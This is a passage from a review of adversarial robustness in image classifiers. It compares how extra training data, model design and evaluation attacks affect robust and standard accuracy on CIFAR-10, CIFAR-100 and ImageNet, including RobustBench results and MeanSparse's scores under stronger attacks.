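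The small effect of data that Zimmerli and colleagues found seems to conflict with the scaling law for CIFAR-10, where more images help about as much as more weights. The CIFAR-10 study is the better guide to what additional data do for an adversarially trained network, because Bartoldson and colleagues varied one quantity at a time and measured data quality separately. Zimmerli and colleagues compared finished networks that also differ in design, training method and source of data. Their count of images doesn't reflect quality, and a billion poorly filtered images may help less than a million good ones.

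### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues still leads the RobustBench ranking, with 42.66 percent robust and 75.22 percent standard accuracy. The dataset has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Additional images help here too, but unlike on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy gains more than robust accuracy. In the 2020 comparison by Gowal and colleagues, extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 30.03 to 36.88 percent and standard accuracy from 60.86 to 69.15 percent.

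Progress on ImageNet has relied less on additional images. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models use no extra data. The usual budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly. In Croce and colleagues' list, a ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96 percent robust accuracy, while the best network, a large vision transformer (Swin-L), has 59.68 percent. Another Swin-L reached 59.56 percent in 2023. The newer networks differ from the ResNet-50 in size, design and training method, so the figures don't separate the effects of each.

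MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks lowered its robust accuracy from 44.78 to 42.25 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 62.12 to 58.92 percent on ImageNet. Both results were just below the robust accuracy of a network without the MeanSparse modification.
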